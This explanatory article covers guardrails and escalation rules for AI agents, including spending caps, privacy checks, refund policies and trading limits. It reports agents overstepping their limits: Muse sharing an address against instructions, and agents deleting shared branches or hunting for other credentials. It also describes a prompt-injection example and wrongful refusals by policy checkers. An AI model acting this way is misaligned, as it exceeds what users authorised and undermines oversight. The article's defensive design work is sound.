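# Guardrails and human-override triggers for autonomous AI agents: transaction caps, privacy boundaries and confidence thresholds

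## What are guardrails and human-override triggers?

A guardrail is a rule or check, enforced by software while an AI agent runs, that limits what the agent may do. A human-override trigger, or escalation rule, is a condition under which the agent must pause and pass the decision to a person. A human override is that person's decision to approve, refuse or correct the action, or to halt the agent. A spending cap on a shopping agent is a guardrail. A requirement to ask before deleting a file is both a guardrail and an escalation rule, because the pause also constrains the agent.

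### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions in other software. It is usually built around a language model, which on its own can only produce text. Some of that text is a tool call, a single request to outside software, such as a payment, a database query or a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). Surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request, until the task ends or someone stops it. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) contrasts a chatbot, which helps a person draft an email, with an agent, which can in theory read a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it.

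A chatbot's mistake usually does no damage until a person acts on it, but an agent's wrong tool call can take effect before anyone reviews it. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle buyers for a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all without Robb realising that anyone was coming. He was out at the time. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left empty-handed, as EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) recounts. Robb could have fixed the messages in a minute if Muse had left them as drafts, but once they were sent, a stranger had his address and no correction could take it back.

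It is unclear whether Muse broke any rule. Robb had left on a setting that let the agent answer Marketplace messages, but he expected it to ask him again before anyone visited. No written rule specified whether permission to reply included permission to invite someone over.

Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. Meta's Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, was open only to personal subscribers paying at least $100 a month until 2 December 2026, when the company extended it to the $20 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats, which means much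 of the activity happens when nobody is watching. With permission, it can fill in saved website logins (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

### Six responses to a proposed action

When an agent proposes an action, the software around it can respond in six ways.

| Response | What happens to the action | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
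| Allow | It runs at once | Read the log afterwards |
| Allow and notify | It runs, and a person receives a message | Undo it, where undoing is possible |
| Warn | It waits behind a warning | Click through, or back out |
| Ask a person | It waits for a decision | Approve, refuse or correct it |
| Refuse | It does not run, though the agent may carry on with the task | Nothing on the spot |
| Halt the run | It does not run, and the agent takes no further steps | Investigate, then restart or abandon the task |

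A warning is a soft limit, which the person at the screen can override. A refusal is a hard limit, which neither the agent nor that person can override. Only someone with authority over the rule can change it. Soft limits come from software that people operate by hand, where whoever typed the order is there to read the warning. An agent comparing prices overnight has no one there to read it, so its designers mostly have to choose among the other five.

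AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three levels of oversight. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator's awareness, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an earlier web-browsing agent, also includes refusal. OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks by how severe the possible harm was and how easily someone could reverse it. The agent had to ask before making payments, sending emails or deleting calendar events. OpenAI barred it from helping to buy or sell stocks at all.

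Refusing an action and halting a run suit different situations. After a refusal, the agent can look for another way to finish the job. This is harmless if it switches from a blocked shop to a permitted one, but worrying if it splits one large payment into several small ones. A halt makes sense when the attempted action suggests that the run has gone wrong, such as when a shopping agent requests payroll records. People can also trigger a halt. Muse's users can watch a browser session, take it over or stop the task, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

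When an agent asks for approval, the reviewer may not answer. AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts as a common mistake, since an agent can stall indefinitely while the reviewer is away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer after a set time or falling back to a safe default. It also recommends that each request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the run history, which the reviewer needs to make an informed decision.

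### One payment, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $150, and the agent finds a pair for $139. The model writes a tool call that names the action (pay), the shop, the item and the amount. The call goes to an enforcement point, where software outside the model checks the action before it takes effect. Ordinary code confirms that $139 is within the $150 limit and that the shop is on a list of permitted sellers, so the request passes. If the model had misplaced a decimal point and asked to pay $1,390, the code would have blocked the payment, regardless of any justification the model gave.

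Many systems then require a person's approval. In ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service that OpenAI built for its agents, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that this approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. (Payment protocols have a stricter, digitally signed form of this record, called a mandate.) The card network issues a payment token only after the approval. The token replaces the real card and has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

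The token can carry a limit as well. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical standard for merchants and the firms that process their payments, provides for single-use tokens with a maximum amount and an expiry. Stripe, a payments company, similarly offers a virtual card for Muse that works only for the approved purchase. This limit holds even if every earlier check has failed, because the company that moves the money enforces it. It also bounds the blast radius, the damage a wrong action could do, so a stolen or misused token for $139 can cost the user about $139.

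A spending limit is more reliable when code enforces it than when it is only written into the model's instructions. A model instructed to "never spend more than $150" would probably comply nearly every time, but its output varies from one run to the next, and it processes the instruction as text alongside the user's request, the shop's product page and everything else in the run. This also leaves an opening for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. For example, someone could add a line to a product page claiming that the user has raised the limit to $2,000, and the model might act on it. Code that compares the purchase amount with the limit is unaffected because it doesn't read the product page.

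Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* reports that, by Robb's account, he told Muse to stop sharing his address, then tested the instruction with friends, and Muse shared the address again. One user's informal test cannot show how often such instructions fail, but it does show that an agent can break an explicit instruction aimed at exactly the behaviour in question, even one given after the agent has apologised. OpenAI was suitably modest about Operator, writing only of "encouraging the model to adhere to this policy". AWS, by contrast, tells developers to encode their tiers as rules at a gateway, which are checked before the agent can act.

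Outside code can check only what appears in the request, and as GeekRadar points out, the correct price for the wrong shoe size is a plausible total. It also covers only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can reach a shop where the user's card is already on file, a cap at the wallet doesn't limit purchases there. The permissions of connected accounts therefore matter as much as the rules written for the agent. Even if text manipulates the agent, it cannot open a folder that its login cannot open. For OpenAI's workplace agents, the practical data boundary depends partly on permissions in the systems where the data live, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

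Some designs use a second AI system to check the first. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Meta has a separate agent, Sentinel, that helps make sure Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved. Such a checker can assess the meaning of a message, which a numerical comparison cannot do, but it can also make errors of judgment.

### Quantities, categories and estimates

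Every guardrail needs a trigger, a condition that sets off one of the six responses. There are three kinds of trigger, which differ in practice by the information each requires.

The simplest trigger is a fixed quantity, such as an amount of money, a number of emails or a length of time. Visa and OpenAI have announced plans to let users set spending caps and merchant restrictions for their agents, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. To enforce a cap, the software compares a number in the tool call with the limit. Both must use the same units, so that 150 dollars is not treated as 150 yen. A limit of $100 per purchase would still allow ten purchases of $95, totalling $950, so a cumulative cap also requires a running total. Quantity triggers are simple and reliable because the software does not need to understand the purchase, but for the same reason they cannot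 detect errors such as the wrong shoe size.

A category trigger responds to the type of action or data involved, such as an irreversible act, a medical record or a payment to an unfamiliar shop. It works only if the action or data is labelled correctly. Sometimes the label follows from the tool, since a request to the "send email" function is an attempt to send an email. Meta can therefore let a user allow Muse to read mail but not send it. Similarly, OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for any action that can write data. Labelling is much harder when the category depends on content. Robb's address went out in an ordinary chat message, through a function he had approved for such messages. To stop it, software would have had to recognise the text as a home address and work out whether this buyer should have it yet.

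With an estimate trigger, the agent must escalate when its confidence that it is right falls below a set level, the confidence threshold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI* describes a similar but looser rule, under which an agent that runs into ambiguity does not proceed on its own. An estimate trigger could in principle catch errors that nobody thought to list, such as a wrong shoe size or a misread request. But a tool call has no field for doubt comparable to its amount field, so some system has to produce the confidence estimate. That estimate also has to be calibrated, meaning that actions rated 90 per cent likely to be right turn out right about 90 per cent of the time. If an agent is wrong but its confidence is above the threshold, it will not escalate.

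Designers can combine transaction caps, privacy boundaries and confidence thresholds. A rule might let an agent reorder household goods for up to $40 from known shops, but require it to ask the user first if the purchase costs more, the seller is new, or the agent is unsure which product the user meant.

### False positives and false negatives

A guardrail can block or escalate a legitimate action (a false positive, or over-blocking) or let a harmful one through (a false negative, or miss). The pickup at Robb's building was a miss, at least in his view. False positives are already a commercial nuisance. Constantin reported OpenAI's warning that shops' risk systems can flag legitimate agent purchases as fraud and decline or cancel them.

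Tightening a rule usually reduces misses but increases false positives. Suppose agents propose 1,000 purchases, of which 10 are mistakes. A rule that escalates every purchase over $200 sends 60 to a person, including 4 of the mistakes, resulting in 56 false positives and 6 misses. Lowering the cap to $100 sends 250 to a person, including 7 of the mistakes, resulting in 243 false positives and 3 misses. If reviewers spot every mistake sent to them, the tighter rule catches three more mistakes but adds 187 needless interruptions.

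The trade-off arises because good and bad purchases overlap in price. If every mistake cost more than $500 and every legitimate order cost less, a $500 cap would separate them perfectly. Moving the cap can't separate good and bad purchases at the same price, but better information can. For example, checking the shoe size in the basket against the size in the request might reduce both kinds of error. Some rules can also be tightened with almost no downside, such as a ban on stock trading for an agent that only buys groceries.

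At the far end of the scale, some businesses shut agents out altogether. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. If such a block works, it stops all bad agent purchases but also all the good ones.

Dots and Muse are closer to that end than their advertising suggests. Both require the user's approval for every purchase, so every legitimate purchase is a false positive under the definition above. Each approval takes only a glance and a fingerprint, which is far less trouble than a cancelled order, but the approvals also remove much of the convenience that the agent was supposed to provide. Steele quotes OpenAI as expecting that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, approving them in advance within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods.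 Those limits will matter much more once the user no longer sees each order.

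## How does a developer turn a possible harm into an enforceable rule?

A manager can tell staff not to waste the company's money, but software at an enforcement point can only compare values and look up labels. A developer therefore has to restate each harm in terms that such a check can settle. The work takes six steps:

1. Name the harm and who would suffer it.
2. Name the action that would cause it.
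3. Find a quantity or category that software can observe before the action takes effect.
4. Choose the limit.
5. Choose the response, such as asking a person or refusing.
6. Name who may change the rule.

A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests by chat. The agent can look up orders, read customer records and issue refunds. The retailer fears that the agent will refund too much, open the wrong customer's record or reject a valid claim.

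Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a similar form for each rule and adds a field for evidence, such as a signed log entry, so that an auditor can later tell whether the rule ran. Koch also warns that some requirements cannot be turned into rules that code enforces. Code can check a purchasing agent's orders against a list of approved vendors, but it has no value to check before the purchase that would show whether the agent ranked suppliers fairly. Koch therefore leaves fairness to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

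### Finding the harms

Many teams start with guardrails for the risks they already know about and add more as new failures turn up. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends roughly this approach. It takes little effort, and it works as long as the first failure of each kind is survivable. For harms that must not happen even once, safety engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause damage, carried out before any damage occurs.

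One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT and common in aviation. It looks for unsafe control actions, meaning instructions that lead to harm in some circumstances even if every component works as designed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI agents. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then restates each value as a loss that would violate it. The next steps are to work out which behaviour would cause each loss and decide which losses deserve a rule. For the invented retailer, customers value privacy and getting their money back, so the losses include leaking a customer's record and refusing a valid refund. A developer who only listed dangers might well leave out the refused refund, because it isn't dangerous.

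Doshi and colleagues use the example of a calendar agent that resolves clashes by moving meetings and emailing the people affected. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent's email tells the user's colleagues why their meeting has moved. No tool has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked the system. Doshi and colleagues derived two rules from this case. The agent must not email anyone details that are private from that person, and it must email every attendee after each change. They checked the approach on a formal model rather than a working agent. In the model, the rules excluded the unsafe sequences and left safe ones possible, but the check could not show whether the analyst had thought of the right losses.

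*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) provides a checklist of six ways a control action can be unsafe: it can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. For the refund tool, an absent action is a valid refund that never goes out, an incorrect one is a refund for the wrong amount, and a mistimed one is a refund paid before the goods come back. "Prolonged" hardly applies to a single payment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds second-level, if-then constraints that state what happens once the first constraint has failed. For example, if the agent has already overpaid a customer, further refunds to that account stop and the finance team receives a notice.

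Three tools and six questions give the retailer 18 cases to think through, which might take an afternoon, but the numbers grow quickly. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), even a small system with 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to a loss. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of other safety measures, which seems sensible here too.

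### A refund that is too large

A refund is too large when it exceeds what the retailer owes the customer. When the agent calls the refund tool, a rule can compare the requested amount with the order's unrefunded balance, which is what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. The amount alone is a poor guide, since $400 may be right for a $400 coat while $90 is wrong for a $60 kettle. Payment records show both the original payment and any earlier refunds, so the check does not depend on anything the customer or the agent has written.

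The first limit is easy to choose and can be a hard one, because no refund should exceed the balance. But the balance check would still allow a full refund on an expensive item when the customer deserved only a partial one, so the retailer adds an escalation rule for refunds above $200. That figure is a placeholder, since setting it properly requires data on past losses and legitimate use.

Even a simple limit can change when a developer writes it as code. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which documents the language AWS uses for such rules, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the sample code permits only amounts below 500. It would block a refund of exactly $500. AWS also offers a tool that converts plain-language rules into code. AWS warns that the wording must be precise, and its example for the tool gives the same limit as "less than $500". Because the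 two wordings differ only at exactly $500, someone has to test that value.

If the agent requests a refund above the balance, the enforcement software refuses and gives a reason, so that the agent can correct itself. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer who paid with a gift card and wants the refund on a Mastercard. The Mastercard is valid and on the customer's profile, so it passes a general check, but a refund-specific check against the order's payment history blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent explains the policy, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the second call goes through. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 199 runs in simulated airline and retail service in which the enforcement software denied at least one call. The agent still completed the task in 160 of them.

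### Another customer's record

The harm begins when the agent reads a private record, because it can then repeat the contents, so the check has to come before the read. Each chat starts with a login, so software can compare the account that logged in with the account number in the tool call. This is a category trigger with two values, same or different, and a limit of zero mismatches. The software refuses a mismatched request instead of sending it to a support worker, who would nearly always have to say no. A single mismatch may be a mistyped number, but repeated ones look like guessing, so a second rule halts the run after three mismatches.

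The retailer can go further and give the agent a login that opens only the current customer's record. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that an organisation must prevent any harm that is both irreversible and larger than it can tolerate, rather than rely only on detecting and undoing it. One way to do this is to deny the agent a permission entirely.

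Matching the login to the account doesn't confirm who is using it, so the check would let in a thief who has the customer's password and block a man asking about his wife's order. The check also needs a customer login to compare against. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task that tests whether an agent picks the correct customer when two accounts closely resemble each other. If a staff member started such a task by typing a name, there would be no customer login to match, and the agent could open the wrong account without breaking the rule.

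### Refusing a valid refund

Blocking tool calls cannot prevent this harm, because the harm comes from a call the agent never makes. The developer has to attach the rule to another event, and closing the case is a good option. Before the agent can close a case where the customer asked for a refund, code checks the order date, the scan of the returned parcel and the refund history. If these satisfy the policy and no refund has gone out, the code sends the case to a person. Doshi and colleagues call a rule that requires an action, rather than forbidding one, a mustlist.

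Guardrails can cause wrongful refusals. In a simulated marketplace case in *TACT-Bench* (2026), the back office had already approved a refund. The assistant verified the customer, read the approval, confirmed the details and requested the payment. A model that checks tool calls against the written policy blocked the request three times because there was no separate proof that the claim review was complete, even though the policy treated the approval as that proof. The assistant passed the case to a human agent, and the customer did not receive the refund during the episode.

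Checks that reduce violations can also block permissible actions, so both effects need measuring. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In simulated retail service, the checks cut violations from 188 to 40 over 456 runs. When replayed on runs that had completed their task without them, the checks would have refused 109 calls, 57 of which a strong model judged permissible. Wrongful refusals are easiest to find in successful runs, so their share of all refusals may be lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

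A retailer that measures only money wrongly paid can get a perfect score by refusing everyone. It therefore also needs a target for over-blocking, such as refusing at most 1 per cent of valid requests. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests in a month, 9,000 of them valid, and the system refuses 1,100. Staff recheck a random sample of 220 refusals and find that 44 were wrong. This suggests that about 220 of all the refusals were wrong, or 2.4 per cent of valid requests. That is more than double the target, even though four out of five refusals in the sample were right.

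Valid refunds that are approved only after human review need a separate limit, say 5 per cent, because a delay usually harms the customer less than a refusal. Tracking wrongful refusals by type of action also helps, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of rule enforcement for robots, recommends it for real deployments. The study reports no wrongful refusals in 1,000 simulated trials but attributes this to an unusually clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. By tracking them this way, the retailer might discover that most of its wrongful refusals involve gifts, where the person returning the item is not the person who paid.

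The rules for the three harms come out as follows.

| Step | Refund too large | Another customer's record | Valid refund refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Issue a refund | Read a record | Close a case without paying |
| What software observes | Amount against unrefunded balance | Account in the call against account logged in | Order date, return scan, refund history |
| Limit | Never above the balance; review above $200 | No mismatch | No eligible case closed unpaid; at most 1% of valid refunds refused |
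| Response | Refuse, or ask a person | Refuse; halt after three attempts | Ask a person |
| Who may change it | Head of finance | Privacy officer | Head of customer service |

Different people own these rules because their interests conflict. Finance saves money when the agent refuses a refund, and customer service closes complaints faster when the agent pays one. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the same conflict between an agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and one that blocks refunds above a threshold. IMDA also recommends that users not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A support worker who may refund up to $100 should not be able to run an agent that refunds up to $200.

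### Ranking harms by severity, reversibility and blast radius

Because reviewers' time is limited, teams usually decide which actions need the strictest control by looking at severity, reversibility and blast radius. Severity is how bad the direct result would be. *AURA-Eval* (2026) gives the example of a $500 transfer compared with a $500,000 one. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, and blast radius is how much a failure could affect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". It also considers whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could shape the inputs.

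Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent who made the change must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A refund fails this test because the money is in the customer's account and the retailer cannot take it back alone. Reading out another customer's address also fails, because deleting the chat does not make the listener forget it. Wrongly refusing a refund is the most reversible of the three, because the retailer can pay later and apologise, but a late payment may not repair the loss to a customer who needed the money for rent.

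However, a developer must still consider severity as well as reversibility. A mistaken $3 refund is irreversible but does little harm, while a reversible outage can do serious damage before anyone ends it. A system that refuses every irreversible action will also refuse much of a shop's routine work. *POLAR* (2026), which blocks tool calls with low reversibility, scored worse on some retail tasks, plausibly because it refused legitimate customer requests.

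The rating should apply to each call, including its details, rather than to the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) illustrates this with narrow and broad uses of the same tool, such as reading a few records and exporting them in bulk. People may also disagree about the ratings. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of 148 reviewed ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Because the only reviewer was a co-author, this comparison cannot measure accuracy, but it shows how much the ratings depend on what counts as undoing an action.

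### What published guidance recommends

AWS's three tiers (act, act and notify, wait for approval) sort actions by impact and reversibility. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets a stricter baseline that lets read-only operations go ahead, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Even a $3 refund would wait for a person. Reading another customer's record would go ahead, because it is a read-only operation, unless a separate access control stopped it. A developer who copied the baseline without working through the harms would get two of the retailer's three rules wrong.

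On that page, AWS also warns against letting a language model assign the tier if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, since planted text could lead it to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed code should make the final classification. It can combine the type of action with signals such as time of day, request frequency and recent anomalies. AWS also allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a routine pattern once, as long as each approval covers a specific operation and someone can revoke it.

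OpenAI's 2025 guide has two triggers for human intervention. The first is repeated failure, such as an agent that still does not understand a customer after several attempts. The second is a high-risk action, such as cancelling an order, making a payment or authorising a large refund. Developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The guide does not define "large", and it expects developers to relax oversight of high-risk actions as confidence in the agent grows. The repeated-failure trigger is useful because it can bring in a human when the agent keeps misunderstanding a customer with a valid claim, even if no high-risk action is involved.

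The May 2026 version of Singapore's framework separates the impact of a mistake from its likelihood. Access to sensitive data and irreversible actions increase the impact, while greater autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to outside systems make mistakes more likely. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions (including payments) and unusual behaviour, and suggests that users could set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. It prefers access controls to written instructions, and advises denying an action by default when no reviewer is reachable or no approval policy covers it.

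The framework includes a worked case from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT help desk with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of tickets, including password resets, fell into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible because the password can be changed again, but if the agent resets it for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads before the next reset.

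### Rules drawn from Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes rules based on real mistakes, with examples adapted from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in auto mode a second model checks risky actions in place of the user.

In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies can exist on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The harm would have been lost work, possibly other people's. The resulting rule blocks irreversible destruction that the user has not clearly authorised, and a vague request does not count as authorisation. Because the user's intent can't be observed,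 someone who did want the server copies deleted has to ask again more precisely.

A user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, which could have destroyed a colleague's computation. The rule blocks an action on a target that the agent inferred and the user did not name. But the checking model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the search results, so it cannot distinguish a job identifier found by search from one the agent made up. It would also block the deletion if the agent had guessed the right job.

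In the third case, the agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Those credentials might have belonged to a different task, so using them would have given the agent access nobody had granted it for this one. Anthropic's rule blocks scanning for usable credentials, but it depends on a check recognising that a search is for credentials, and Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files run without that check. An agent that came across a password in an ordinary file would not trigger the rule until it tried to use the password.

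Consent is the hardest thing to observe in these cases. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checking model had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The retailer has the same problem when a customer types "yes, go ahead" after the agent has mentioned both a refund and an exchange.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

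- It is overeager, and does more than the user would approve in order to finish the task.
- It makes an honest mistake about the blast radius, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- Prompt injection has redirected it.
- The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time.

A rule about the action has the advantage of working the same way in all four cases, because the check does not need to work out why the agent is trying to overpay. The cause matters more after a refusal. An agent that made an honest mistake will probably use the reason for the refusal to correct itself, but a hijacked or misaligned one could use it to look for a way around the rule. Auto mode therefore tells the agent to look for a safer path, and hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.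 It also blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings, so the agent cannot give itself the authority to change the rule.

### Many small refunds

The retailer wants to avoid losing money, but its rule checks each refund separately, so it can lose a lot through refunds that the rule allows. Suppose a customer returns a $900 sofa. A single $900 refund would go to a person, but five refunds of $180 would not, because each is below the $200 threshold and none exceeds the remaining balance. Or suppose the agent misreads a notice about late deliveries and grants $40 to each of 5,000 customers. The retailer would lose $200,000 even though every payment passed both checks.

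Developers can easily leave this gap open. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a forum for Shopify developers, proposes a cap on each refund, a pause after a streak of errors and a tamper-resistant record of every action. It sets no cumulative limit and no target for how many valid refunds are refused. Mathematical proof does not close the gap either. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses a proof checker to verify that permitted calls comply with a formal policy, yet a model that judged the results still flagged some runs. Some flags were errors by the judge, but others concerned requirements missing from the formal policy, including a limit on cumulative use.

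In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a day. When a price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once, every order passed its own check, but the total loss exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. The individual caps were enough with ten agents, but with a thousand the loss reached 48 times the limit. These multiples depend on the simulated prices and behaviour, but the failure does not, because a check on one order does not take the total into account.

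The remedy is a shared running total that software updates before each payment. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, this kept every run within the limit. When a $1.5 million transfer was split into small pieces, individual caps let all of it through, while the shared total let through $459,000. Stopping the agents only after losses appeared worked less well because some payments had already gone out by then. With a delay in reporting, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

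The invented retailer could keep totals for each order, customer and day across all its agents. The order total would send the sofa case to a person at the second payment, and the daily total would stop the late-delivery refunds partway through. But a running total only approximates the harm. If the retailer recalled a faulty heater, thousands of valid refunds would arrive together and hit the daily limit. The shared budget in the simulation had a similar drawback, admitting only 14 per cent of the orders in the sudden burst. Actual losses can also exceed the recorded total if the software misclassifies a payment or underestimates how often losses occur together. For a legitimate surge, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that an authorised person approve a separate, recorded allowance and leave the ordinary limit unchanged.

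## How large should a cap on trades be?

The $200 refund threshold for the invented retailer was a placeholder. Stock trading offers real figures. Brokers have put numerical limits on autonomous software for many years, and when those limits failed, regulators published the limits and what got past them. The software in these cases was conventional code rather than an AI agent, but that makes little difference because a cap works the same way however an order is generated.

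### What the rules require

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires US brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), software must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total credit or capital threshold. It must also stop orders that look like errors because their price or size is out of range, singly or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates. The rule sets no figures, so each broker chooses its own limits. The broker documents its controls and reviews them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

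EU law has similar requirements. The technical standards on algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, require a firm to check each order before sending it against a price range and upper limits on value, number of shares and number of messages. A firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. A throttle must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it. The UK kept these standards when it left the EU. British rules also require "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" that prevent erroneous orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined Citigroup's London trading firm for breaking those rules.

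### The worst loss before a stop

Suppose a trading agent malfunctions and keeps sending the largest order its cap allows. The loss is roughly:

Worst loss = order cap × orders per minute × minutes to detection × loss per unit traded

If an agent places 30 orders a minute, each at the cap of 1,000 shares, and the firm takes ten minutes to detect the problem, the agent trades 300,000 shares. If the firm has lost 50 cents a share by the time it has reversed the unwanted trades, its total loss is $150,000.

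The failure of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, gives real values for each term. Knight's router split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old function once an order was filled, and had not retested the function after the move. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

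In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades for more than 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. A cap on the size of each order would have done almost nothing, because the trades averaged only about 99 shares. A stop based on time would have helped far more. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, so stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million if the loss had built up evenly.

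"Minutes to detection" has to include the time it takes to stop the orders. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building at the opening, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, lagged when volume was high and could not block orders. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair it while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but the emails were not labelled as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

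### Why one cap is not enough

Knight had a cap on the total. The account that collected the stray trades had a limit of $2 million, counting shares bought and shares sold short (sold without owning them). But Knight had not linked that limit to order entry, so orders continued after the account passed it. The account's purchases and short sales reached about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in under a second. If software had enforced the limit, and the loss had been the same proportion of the position, Knight would have lost about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent. The account also held positions from other sources, so a hard limit might have interrupted ordinary business on other days, but that would have cost far less than the $460 million Knight lost.

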